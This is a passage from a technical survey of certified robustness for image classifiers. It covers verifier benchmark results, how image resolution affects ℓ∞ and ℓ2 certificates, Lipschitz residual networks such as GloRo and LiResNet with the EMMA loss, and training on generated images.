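| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Two other tools solved four and three instances, all by finding counterexamples. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs an attack and then linear relaxation without branching. It found as many counterexamples as the two best verifiers but did not prove robustness for any instance. So simple attacks are enough for most of the vulnerable images in this sample, and the hard part is proving that the other images are safe.

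The best verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 38 instances and left 22 open. It had solved 42 during selection, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, so the totals are no evidence that the hardest 18 have become solvable. No other tool solved more of the benchmark, even though the selection worked against α,β-CROWN, because those 18 were its own failures and might have been easier for other tools.

A certificate from a complete verifier also depends on a large program being correct. SoundnessBench, another part of the competition, tests this with counterexamples designed to be hard to find. On that benchmark, Ladner and colleagues penalised one answer by α,β-CROWN and eight by NeuralSAT. No verifier in the table above received a penalty on Kaulen's benchmark.

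### Better verifiers or better training

Most of the rise in certified accuracy came from training. The 2020 ImageNet64 network had 10.3% accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised its certified accuracy above that. CC-IBP reached 13.7% certified accuracy, so changes to the network and its training account for at least 3.4 of the 5.0 points gained. On TinyImageNet, CTBENCH evaluated IBP and MTL-IBP in the same library, so a stronger verifier is unlikely to explain their 7.9-point gap.

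Longer time limits also seem to add little. De Palma repeated CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 with the α from the 2024 paper but a third of the time limit per image. Certified accuracy was 63.5% instead of 63.8% at 2/255, and 35.4% instead of 35.3% at 8/255. The networks were newly trained, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the shorter limit clearly did not lower certified accuracy by several points.

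A perfect verifier could still raise certified accuracy moderately. In De Palma's repeated CC-IBP runs, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, exceeded certified accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 3.6 on TinyImageNet, 3.2 on ImageNet64 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Better verification could raise the certified accuracy of these networks by at most those amounts. Some of the uncertified images that withstood AutoAttack are probably vulnerable to attacks it missed.

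Better verifiers have also helped indirectly by making it practical to train with looser bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports results on TinyImageNet as α is lowered from 0.05 to 0.0005, using a related loss that replaces the attack term with guidance from a second network. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the interval term weakened. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the verifier could no longer prove enough of the network's robustness. A faster verifier would probably move that turning point to a lower α, where clean accuracy is higher.

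Verifiers are still far from making the interval term unnecessary. De Palma trained CNN7 networks against attacks alone and tried to certify the first 500 test images of each dataset. He certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or on ImageNet64, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. That is not far below the 19.8% that CTBENCH reports for plain IBP on the full TinyImageNet validation set. But the first 500 TinyImageNet images are easier than average, since a network that can be certified on 27.9% of the full set can be certified on 32.6% of those images.

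## From 32 to 224 pixels: how input dimension affects certificates

A full-size ImageNet image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The extra values affect the conversion between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii, the width of interval bounds and the distances between images. These effects have different causes and are not a single "curse of dimensionality", since the larger distances between images make certification easier.

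### Converting between ℓ∞ and ℓ2

If an adversary changes each of d values by ε, the perturbation has Euclidean length ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate therefore needs a radius of at least ε√d to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε.

| Image size | Values (d) | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 1/255 | 0.43 |
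| 224×224 | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.17 |

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ one loses a great deal even at 32 pixels. The 256-million-parameter network in *LipNeXt* certified 43.3% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 108/255, or 0.42. That radius is slightly too small to cover ℓ∞ radius 2/255, where Kaulen's CNN7 certified 66.0% directly. Converting in the other direction is no better, because an ℓ2 adversary can put the whole perturbation on one value. An ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 therefore implies an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, whatever the image size.

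Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 certificates, and dividing the radius by √d turns them into ℓ∞ certificates. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that no other noise distribution can do much better. Smoothing makes no assumptions about the underlying classifier, so the noise has to hide the perturbation. Otherwise, some classifier could tell noisy copies of the original image from noisy copies of the perturbed one, and the majority vote could change. An ℓ∞ adversary can make perturbations of length ε√d in at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions, and the noise has to hide all of them. For 99% of pixel values, the variance of the noise must therefore grow at least in proportion to d.

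Suppose the leading class gets 75% of the votes under Gaussian noise and the runner-up gets 25%. Certifying ℓ∞ radius 1/255 then requires a standard deviation of 0.32 at 32 pixels and 2.26 at 224 pixels, more than twice the brightness range from 0 to 1. Blum and colleagues prove a minimum about 30 times lower in this example, so their theorem establishes how fast the noise must grow but not exactly how much is necessary.

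*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each value. These limits do not apply to interval bounds, which use the network's weights and work with ℓ∞ perturbations directly.

### Interval bounds and the number of inputs

In the first layer, a unit with weights w has an interval of radius ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has Euclidean length 1 and its n weights are equal in magnitude, each has magnitude 1/√n and the radius is ε√n. With random Gaussian weights of the same length, the radius is about 0.8ε√n.

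Here n counts the inputs to one unit, not the values in the whole image. A 3×3 convolution on a colour image has 27 inputs per unit at any resolution, so its first-layer intervals are no wider at 224 pixels than at 32. Resolution matters when the network reduces a larger image to class scores. If CNN7 kept the same layers on 64-pixel images, each unit in its first fully connected layer would have 131,072 inputs instead of 32,768. That layer's growth factor would rise from 45 to about 90, by the formula for PyTorch's default initialization.

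A network can also shrink a large image at the start by dividing it into larger patches. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained Lipschitz networks whose first layer reduces images of every size to a 16×16 grid.

| Dataset | Image size | Patch size | Step between patches | Inputs per unit (n) | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 5×5 | 2 | 75 | 8.7 |
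| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 7×7 | 4 | 147 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet | 224×224 | 14×14 | 14 | 588 | 24.2 |

If this layer's weight vectors had an ℓ2 norm of 1 and entries of equal magnitude, interval bounds after it would be 2.8 times as wide on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10 at the same ε. Hu and colleagues' networks use ℓ2 bounds, which depend on the layer's largest singular value, and that value need not grow with patch size.

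The wider first-layer interval is still tight, since an adversary can push any one unit to either end of it. The bound becomes loose when later layers combine several units, as in the x − x example.

### Pooling and strided layers

Average pooling replaces each block of values with its mean. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so an interval radius of ε remains ε. When the blocks don't overlap, pooling the input image gives exact bounds. A strided convolution skips some positions, but the stride doesn't change the intervals at the remaining ones.

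So neither operation widens intervals by itself. But fewer values must now represent the image, so each value is usually a mixture of several inputs, and later layers have to separate these inputs by adding and subtracting the mixtures. Interval bounds cannot capture this cancellation, which causes the 0.64k growth factor in the theorem of Mao and colleagues on compressing data to k values and restoring it.

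Mixing inputs widens the intervals even without compression. If one layer applies a random rotation to a patch of 588 values and the next layer reverses it, the patch is unchanged, but by the same theorem the intervals become about 375 times as wide on average. A full-width layer could avoid this by copying its inputs, which a layer that compresses them can't do. The theorem concerns random linear maps, so it suggests why learned strided layers lose precision but doesn't predict how much.

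ℓ2 bounds handle this kind of mixing well. The ImageNet network of Hu and colleagues has 588 filters in its first layer, one for each value in a patch. The layer can therefore act as a rotation, which preserves every ℓ2 distance.

Pooling may also affect robustness itself. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) calculated that averaging over blocks of *a* values shrinks an untrained network's gradient by a factor of √*a*. They trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with each of three kinds of downsampling. The networks with average pooling resisted attacks better than those with strided layers or max pooling, at nearly the same clean accuracy. The benefit was smaller than predicted because training made the gradients about ten times larger.

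### What a fixed ℓ2 radius means at each resolution

Enlarging two images by a factor of s, by copying each pixel into an s×s block, multiplies the ℓ2 distance between them by s, because each squared difference now occurs s² times. Going from 32 to 224 pixels therefore multiplies distances by 7. A perturbation of norm 1/7 on the small image has norm 1 on the large image, and 1/7 is about 36.4/255, almost exactly the smallest standard radius for CIFAR-10.

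The next table converts the usual ℓ2 radii to their 32-pixel equivalents. Its last column gives the share of an image's values that an adversary could change by one brightness level each.

| Image size | ℓ2 radius | Equivalent radius at 32 pixels | Values that can change by one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 36/255 | 36/255 | 42% |
| 64×64 | 36/255 | 18/255 | 11% |
| 224×224 | 36/255 | 5.1/255 | 0.9% |
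| 224×224 | 1 | 36.4/255 | 43% |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend the same adjustment for a different reason. Natural images have similar statistics at different resolutions, so their ℓ2 norm grows in proportion to √d. Scaling the ℓ2 radius in the same way keeps the perturbation the same size relative to the image. An ℓ∞ radius needs no adjustment because it limits the change to each pixel value separately.

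An ImageNet score at 36/255 is therefore a much weaker robustness result than a CIFAR-10 score at the same radius. An ImageNet score at radius 1 is more comparable to a CIFAR-10 score at 36/255. Hu and colleagues reported 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255, so they certified 77% of correct answers. On TinyImageNet, which has a fifth as many classes, their best network without generated data certified 69% of its correct answers at the same radius. The smaller relative perturbation on ImageNet probably explains part of this difference, although the networks and training sets also differ.

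Even an ℓ2 radius of 1 is small by ℓ∞ standards. Changing every value in a 224-pixel image by one brightness level gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, which a certificate at radius 1 doesn't cover.

### Does high dimension rule out robustness?

Averaging each 7×7 block turns a 224-pixel image into a 32-pixel one and divides the ℓ2 norm of any perturbation by at least 7. If a classifier has certificates at radius 1/7 on the small images, placing the averaging step in front of it gives a classifier with certificates at radius 1 on the large images and the same accuracy. Averaging never increases the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation, so for ℓ∞ the same construction keeps the certified radius ε unchanged.

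Higher resolution therefore cannot lower the best possible certified accuracy if the ℓ2 radius grows in proportion to the image's side or the ℓ∞ radius stays fixed. At a fixed ℓ2 radius, higher resolution may raise that accuracy but cannot lower it. Because averaging has a Lipschitz constant of 1/7, a 1-Lipschitz network can multiply its scores by 7 after averaging and still be 1-Lipschitz, which makes every margin 7 times larger.

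Some theorems appear to contradict this. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, where 1 would mean that its images are spread evenly over the cube. If a classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with probability at least

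1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

The number of dimensions does not appear in this bound, although the cube's diagonal grows from 55 at 32 pixels to 388 at 224. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%, so if images were evenly distributed, no classifier could do well at the radius used for ImageNet. The bound has the same form for ℓ∞ perturbations, but at 8/255 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

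Real images are far from evenly distributed. Suppose a class is evenly spread over a smaller cube that covers half the range of each value. U is then 2ᵈ, and the bound is uninformative until ε reaches about 0.33√d, which is 18 at 32 pixels and 129 at 224. Real classes are likely to be much more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

Shafahi and colleagues make this argument about their own theorem. They prove that when handwritten digits are enlarged by a factor of b, the ℓ2 perturbation at which every possible classifier becomes vulnerable also grows by a factor of b. In their experiments with adversarially trained networks at 28, 56 and 112 pixels, the perturbation needed to fool the networks doubled at each step.

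Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-pixel digits with CIFAR-10, which has the same number of classes (ten) and almost the same number of values per image (3,072 against 3,136). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that image complexity explains the differences between datasets more than dimension does.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes other arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable, which also depend on assumptions about the data. One assumes that a smooth function generates images from Gaussian random numbers, and another studies points on two concentric spheres. The paper cites human vision, which seems to be both accurate and robust, as evidence against inevitability. A robust network may still need more parameters as the input dimension grows.

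### Experiments that vary only the resolution

Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues begin with one unit connected to all d input values. Under standard initialization, an ℓ∞ adversary can change its output by about ε√d, as in the interval calculation above. They prove that vulnerability also grows as √d at initialization for a broad class of fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

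To test whether this holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels. Each network had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. They spaced out the convolution weights on larger images so that each filter covered a similar part of the picture. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but after ordinary training the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew like √d, and the networks became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

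Adversarial training weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it, although clean accuracy began to fall at about that point. Networks at all four image sizes could reach similar combinations of accuracy and vulnerability, so the additional vulnerability came from training. This is expected, because enlarging an image adds no information.

The extra detail in real high-resolution images helped adversarial training balance accuracy and robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet images at 256 pixels and compared it with reduced versions. The balance was better at the original size. They measured vulnerability with attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.2/255, a fifth of the smallest standard radius, so the result may not hold for larger perturbations.

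None of the certified-training papers behind the benchmark results above includes a comparable experiment. Their results at 32, 64 and 224 pixels come from datasets that also differ in classes and number of images. Certified training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images would isolate the effect of resolution. Averaging each block of pixels and then applying the 32-pixel classifier would give the same certified accuracy as at 32 pixels, once the ℓ2 radius is scaled, so any shortfall would have to come from the architecture or the training.

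## 2021–2023: Lipschitz residual networks reach full-resolution ImageNet

In 2021, networks with deterministic ℓ2 certificates were still small. A common CIFAR-10 model, 6C2F, had six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, no skip connections and about 2 million parameters. At ℓ2 radius 36/255, the best networks of this kind certified about 60% of test images. A few groups had moved from 32-pixel images to TinyImageNet, but nobody had reported a deterministic result on full ImageNet. In 2023, a residual network with 86 million parameters certified 35.0% of ImageNet validation images. It was trained with GloRo, a method from 2021 that needs little more memory than ordinary training.

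### An extra class for uncertified images

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the network's output. Suppose that the network up to its last layer has Lipschitz constant K, and that the last layer scores class i with the weight vector wᵢ. The gap between the scores of classes j and i then has the Lipschitz constant

K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖·K.

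If j is the predicted class, a perturbation of length ε can reduce its lead over class i by at most ε·K_ji. GloRo adds an artificial class, ⊥, with the score

f_⊥ = the largest value of f_i + ε·K_ji over all classes i other than j.

If the predicted class scores higher than ⊥, no other class can outscore it within the radius, so the prediction is certified. Otherwise, ⊥ has the highest score, so there is no certificate.

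For example, suppose the radius is 0.14 and an image scores 3.0 for "cat", 2.0 for "dog" and 1.9 for "fox". If the constant is 5 for cat against dog and 9 for cat against fox, the dog score can gain 0.7 on the cat score and the fox score can gain 1.26. The score of ⊥ is therefore 1.9 + 1.26 = 3.16. This exceeds the cat score of 3.0, so certification fails because of "fox", even though "dog" is the runner-up. Using a separate constant for each pair never gives a looser bound than the general √2·L rule.

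Since ⊥ is never the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy over the enlarged list of classes penalises every uncertified training image. Gradient descent can lower this loss by raising the correct score or by reducing the Lipschitz constants, which are part of f_⊥. No individual layer has to be 1-Lipschitz. For their main results, Leino and colleagues used a variant that sums the ordinary loss on the clean scores and a penalty on how much the extra class changes the predicted probabilities.

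### Estimating each layer's constant

GloRo multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants to get K, so it needs the largest singular value of every weight matrix W. Power iteration estimates this value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and then by its transpose. Each round brings the vector closer to the direction W stretches most, and the estimate is the factor by which W stretches the current vector.

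Suppose W multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 1. Starting from (1, 1), the first estimate is 2.236. One round turns the vector to point along (9, 1) and gives 2.984, and the next turns it to point along (81, 1) and gives 2.9998. For a convolution, each round can apply the layer and its transpose without writing out the full matrix.

During training, Leino and colleagues saved the power iteration vector between steps. The weights change little at each step, so five rounds were enough for their main networks. The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping too early inflates the certified radius, as Brau and colleagues warn. Leino and colleagues therefore ran power iteration to convergence before certifying. The result does not depend on the image, so they did this only once for each trained network.

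### Can one constant serve every image?

A global Lipschitz constant holds over the whole input space, including regions that contain no realistic images. A local constant holds only in the neighbourhood of one image and may be much smaller, but it must be recomputed for each image. Earlier work had suggested that certification needed local constants.

Leino and colleagues prove that global constants are sufficient in principle. If a classifier certifies a finite set of images at radius ε using local constants, any two of those images with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would need two different labels. A new classifier can then give every input the prediction of its nearest image in the set, and use the input's distance from the resulting decision boundary as the score. This distance has Lipschitz constant 1 everywhere, and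 each image in the set is at least ε from the boundary, so the global constant certifies them all.

The proof does not show that training will find such a function, or that the product over layers will be close to its true constant. To test the second point, Leino and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs between which the scores changed steeply. The steepest slope they found was 83% of the computed bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on TinyImageNet. The search is harder with more input values, so part of the apparent looseness on TinyImageNet may come from the search. On CIFAR-10, using the measured slope in place of the bound would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The 64% figure is not a valid certificate, but it roughly indicates how much the loose bound reduced certified accuracy.

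Replacing ReLU with MinMax activations also raised GloRo's certified accuracy, from 51.0% to 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.6% to 22.4% on TinyImageNet. MinMax groups units into pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller one. Because it only reorders the values, it preserves the vector's norm, whereas ReLU discards negative values.

### Accuracy and computation in 2021

The table compares training methods on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. BCP, published by Lee and others in 2020, uses local Lipschitz bounds. The timings for Wong and colleagues' method come from a different graphics card.

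| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per epoch | Memory per image | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7% | 0.0% | 1.8 | 2.5 MB | – |
| Wong and colleagues | 60.1% | 50.9% | 517 | 101 MB | 42 minutes |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 47.5 | 12.7 MB | 5.8 seconds |
| GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | 6.9 | 3.6 MB | 0.4 seconds |

GloRo was not clearly the most accurate method available. Leino and colleagues also list two methods that make every convolution orthogonal, with reported certified accuracies of 58.7% and 59.1%. GloRo's main advantage for larger problems was its low memory use. On TinyImageNet, it used 10.4 MB per image and certified 22.4% of images, while BCP used 715 MB per image and certified 20.1%.

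The TinyImageNet results also suggest that the network was too small. It reached 35.9% clean accuracy with standard training, barely above the 35.5% it reached with GloRo, so it classified poorly even without the robustness requirement. The comparison is rough because the standard run stopped after 58 epochs, while GloRo ran for 800.

### Why ordinary residual blocks defeat the bound

A residual block computes x + g(x), where the branch g usually contains two or three layers with nonlinearities between them. Residual connections had made much deeper networks trainable in ordinary deep learning. But Hu and colleagues report in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that several papers had found residual networks reached lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than plain convolutional ones.

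They blame how the bound treats the addition in a residual block, x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant L_g, the block's constant is at most 1 + L_g. With L_g = 1, each block doubles the bound, so 18 blocks multiply it by 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and shrink the certified radius by the same factor.

The rule 1 + L_g assumes that a change in x and the resulting change in g(x) point in the same direction. If they are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is only √2 times as long as either, and 18 such blocks together multiply lengths by 512. Hu and colleagues argue that the two changes are unlikely to align, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

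The two changes can partly cancel each other. If g(x) = −0.5x, the block outputs 0.5x and its true constant is 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5. Over 18 such blocks, the computed bound grows to about 1,478 while the true constant falls below 0.000004.

Training against the bound can keep it small only by weakening the branches. For the product over 18 blocks to stay below 2, the average branch needs a Lipschitz constant of about 0.04. A block with such a weak branch mostly copies its input.

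### A linear branch

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the nonlinearity out of the branch. Their block computes

x + Conv(x),

where Conv is a single convolution, and a MinMax activation follows the addition. Adding x to a convolution of x is the same as applying one slightly different convolution. Its weights are those of Conv, with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration on this combined convolution estimates the constant of the whole block directly. If Conv multiplies its input by −0.5, the combined convolution multiplies it by 0.5, and the estimate converges to 0.5.

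They call a network of such blocks a LiResNet, short for linear residual network. The new design removes the error inside each block, but multiplying the blocks' Lipschitz bounds can still overestimate the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, because the directions that one block stretches most may not be those that the next one stretches most.

A linear residual block can represent only functions that an ordinary convolutional layer can also represent, so any advantage over a plain convolutional network must come from training. The skip connection gives gradients a direct path through the network, and a block with small branch weights starts close to the identity. Hu and colleagues also divide each branch by the square root of the number of blocks and give every channel a learned multiplier.

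In the complete network, one convolution reduces the image to a 16×16 grid, and the blocks then keep the grid size and number of channels constant. Another convolution and a dense layer turn the result into a vector of 2,048 values, or 4,096 for ImageNet. The last layer computes the class scores from this vector.

### EMMA and the changing rival

With more classes, the original GloRo loss becomes less efficient because the score of ⊥ depends only on the closest rival class. The other rivals enter the loss with their ordinary scores, without any allowance for perturbations. When training pushes the closest rival away, another may take its place, which the next step must then push away. Hu and colleagues counted how often an image's closest rival changed between consecutive epochs. During the first 100 epochs, this happened for over 30% of images on TinyImageNet but only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

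Their replacement, called Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), makes an allowance for every rival at once. Let y be the correct class. The radius currently certified against rival i is

κᵢ = (f_y − f_i)/K_yi.

EMMA limits this radius to between 0 and the training radius ε, calls the result ε̃ᵢ, and computes

loss = −log [exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_i + ε̃ᵢ·K_yi)],

where the sum includes the correct class with nothing added to its score. There are three possible cases for each rival:

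- If the rival scores above the correct class, nothing is added, and the loss treats it as ordinary cross-entropy would.
- If the correct class leads but is not yet certified against this rival, the rival's score rises to a tie.
- If it is certified at the full radius, the rival's score rises by ε·K_yi and stays below the correct score.

Suppose ε = 0.14, all the pair constants are 5, the correct class scores 3.0 and three rivals score 2.8, 2.7 and 1.0. GloRo sets ⊥ to 2.8 + 0.7 = 3.5, using only the first rival's score. EMMA changes the rivals' scores to 3.0, 3.0 and 1.7, so training pushes the first two down equally. The optimiser has to treat ε̃ᵢ as a constant. Otherwise a tied rival's adjusted score would equal f_y for any value of f_i, and f_i would drop out of the loss.

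Adding the full ε·K_yi to every rival logit from the start would be simpler, and Tsuzuku and colleagues had used a similar loss. Hu and colleagues found that this simpler approach constrained the network more strongly and gave worse results overall. To avoid underfitting, they had to weaken the data augmentation or reduce the training radius, which widened the gap between clean and certified accuracy.

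The next table compares the two-part GloRo loss with EMMA on a LiResNet with 12 blocks of 256 channels. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | GloRo loss | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.6% / 66.2% | 80.4% / 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.8% / 37.3% | 54.2% / 37.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 45.8% / 28.8% | 43.6% / 30.0% |

The gain in certified accuracy grows with the number of classes, from 0.1 to 1.2 points, though the paper gives 30.3% for the last figure elsewhere. EMMA also lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 and 2.2 points on the two datasets with more classes. For a plain convolutional network, the gains in certified accuracy were 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points, which fits the explanation less well. There is no such comparison on ImageNet, where the changing-rival problem should be worst.

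### Results up to full ImageNet

The following table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The small LiResNet has 6 blocks of 128 channels and 5 million parameters. The large one has 12 blocks of 512 channels and 49 million parameters, or 588 channels and 86 million parameters on ImageNet. The second column shows the earlier method with the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Hu and colleagues.

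| Dataset | Best earlier method | Small LiResNet | Large LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.3% / 65.8% | 78.7% / 64.4% | 81.3% / 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.5% / 36.5% | 52.1% / 36.3% | 55.2% / 38.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 36.9% / 23.4% | 40.8% / 29.0% | 44.6% / 30.6% |
| ImageNet | – | – | 45.6% / 35.0% |

The earlier CIFAR results come from SLL, a 236-million-parameter network with many wide dense layers. The small LiResNet nearly matched SLL's certified accuracy with a fortieth of the parameters and had higher clean accuracy. The largest improvement was 7.2 points, on TinyImageNet. These figures come from training on real images only, and adding generated images further raised the results on the three smaller datasets.

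Much of the improvement over 2021 came from changes other than the residual design. A plain convolutional network with six backbone layers of 256 channels, trained with EMMA, reached 64.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4% for the original GloRo network. Replacing its convolutions with linear residual blocks added 1.5 points. On TinyImageNet, the plain network reached 27.4%, five points above the original, and the LiResNet of the same size scored about three points higher than the plain network.

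Hu and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 400 epochs using eight A100 GPUs. They increased the training radius from 0.1 to 2 times the test radius over the first half of training, then held it constant. They write that other Lipschitz methods could in principle be trained on ImageNet, but that those with orthogonal convolutions did not easily fit in memory at 224 pixels. Their comparison therefore includes no other deterministic method on ImageNet.

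Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Branch and bound took days on ImageNet64, though it was certifying against ℓ∞ perturbations. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that randomized smoothing certified more ImageNet images at the same radius, but it needs about 100,000 forward passes per image and typically allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

Although 36/255 is a small perturbation at this resolution, the network's clean accuracy was 10.6 points above its certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from real vulnerability and how much from a loose bound.

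### How deep the networks could go

Hu and colleagues trained three architectures with EMMA, all 256 channels wide, to separate the effect of the block from that of the loss. The table gives certified accuracy. The conventional residual blocks have two convolutions, and the other blocks have one.

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolutional | Conventional residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
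| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6% | 38.0% |

The plain network lost accuracy at 12 layers and failed to train at 18. The conventional residual network's accuracy barely changed with depth, although Hu and colleagues write that it also got worse. Its skip connections kept it trainable, but the extra blocks didn't improve its accuracy, as one would expect if the bound forces their branches to stay weak. At 12 blocks, the LiResNet was 7.1 points ahead of the plain network on CIFAR-10, even though the two can represent the same functions.

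The LiResNet could be made deeper still, but this raised certified accuracy only slightly. Going from 6 to 36 blocks raised it from 65.5% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.2% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, it rose from 29.8% to 30.7% at 24 blocks, then fell to 30.4% at 36. Most of these gains came by 18 blocks. The ImageNet network had 12 blocks, and no deeper version was reported.

### Underfitting and the distance from ordinary networks

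In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) describe underfitting as the main weakness of LiResNet. They report diminishing returns beyond about 12 blocks and 512 channels, a size at which the network still could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They hypothesize that any looseness in the layers' Lipschitz bounds compounds from block to block. On this account, training against the inflated product of these bounds restricts a deep network more than robustness requires, so its additional parameters do little to help it fit the data. They therefore added large orthogonal dense layers near the end of the network instead of more convolutional blocks.

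Underfitting may not be the whole explanation. In the earlier paper, Hu and colleagues used extra augmentation on TinyImageNet because they found the dataset easy to overfit. Generated images also helped on all three smaller datasets, which would be unexpected if the networks' only limitation were too little capacity to fit their training data.

Lipschitz residual networks were still far less accurate than ordinary networks. The *Recipe* paper filtered generated images with a standard classifier pretrained on 940 million images. With only its last layer retrained, this classifier reached 94% on CIFAR-10, 86% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on TinyImageNet. The large LiResNet was behind by about 13, 31 and 37 points. The classifier's extra data makes the comparison unequal, but the gap grew with the number of classes.

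A more controlled experiment on ImageNet also gives evidence that more classes make robust training harder. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets on subsets of 100 to 1,000 classes, both with ordinary cross-entropy and for robustness at radius 1. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 10%, and the robust network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30%. They suggest that it becomes harder to keep regions with different labels 2ε apart as the number of boundaries grows.

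They also point out that some ImageNet images are mislabelled and many show several objects, so robustly predicting a single label may be the wrong goal. These labelling problems can explain only part of the shortfall, since the combined system ACES had reached 80.0% clean accuracy on the same dataset. Transformers were not an easy fix either, as the Lipschitz versions that Hu and colleagues tried on the CIFAR datasets certified fewer images than LiResNet.

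## 2023–2025: training on generated images

Researchers can also enlarge a training set with generated images instead of new photographs. Adding images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step, raised the large LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.9% to 70.0%. It isn't obvious why this should work, because a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier has no extra source of information about what cats or lorries look like.

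### What a generator can add

The idea of training on generated images came from adversarial training. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator and a non-robust classifier on the original images. They used the classifier to label a million generated images, then trained the robust network on a mixture of these and the real ones. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, images from a diffusion model raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 60.7%.

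The method relies on accurate labels being much easier to obtain than robust predictions. The classifier that labelled the generated images was right on 95.7% of unperturbed test images. By training on many of these labelled images, the robust network learns where the classes lie between the original photographs.

Gowal and colleagues prove that three conditions are enough for a network of unlimited capacity to learn as well from generated images as from the true distribution:

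- The labelling classifier is right about every realistic image.
- The generator does not produce adversarial examples for that classifier.
- The generator can produce images from every part of the realistic range.

The last condition requires coverage, so many of the generated images can be unrealistic, though a network of limited capacity needs images that follow the true distribution more closely. To test how poor the images could be, Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class and sampled extremely blurry pictures from it. Training with one blurry picture for every four real ones still added 0.9 points.

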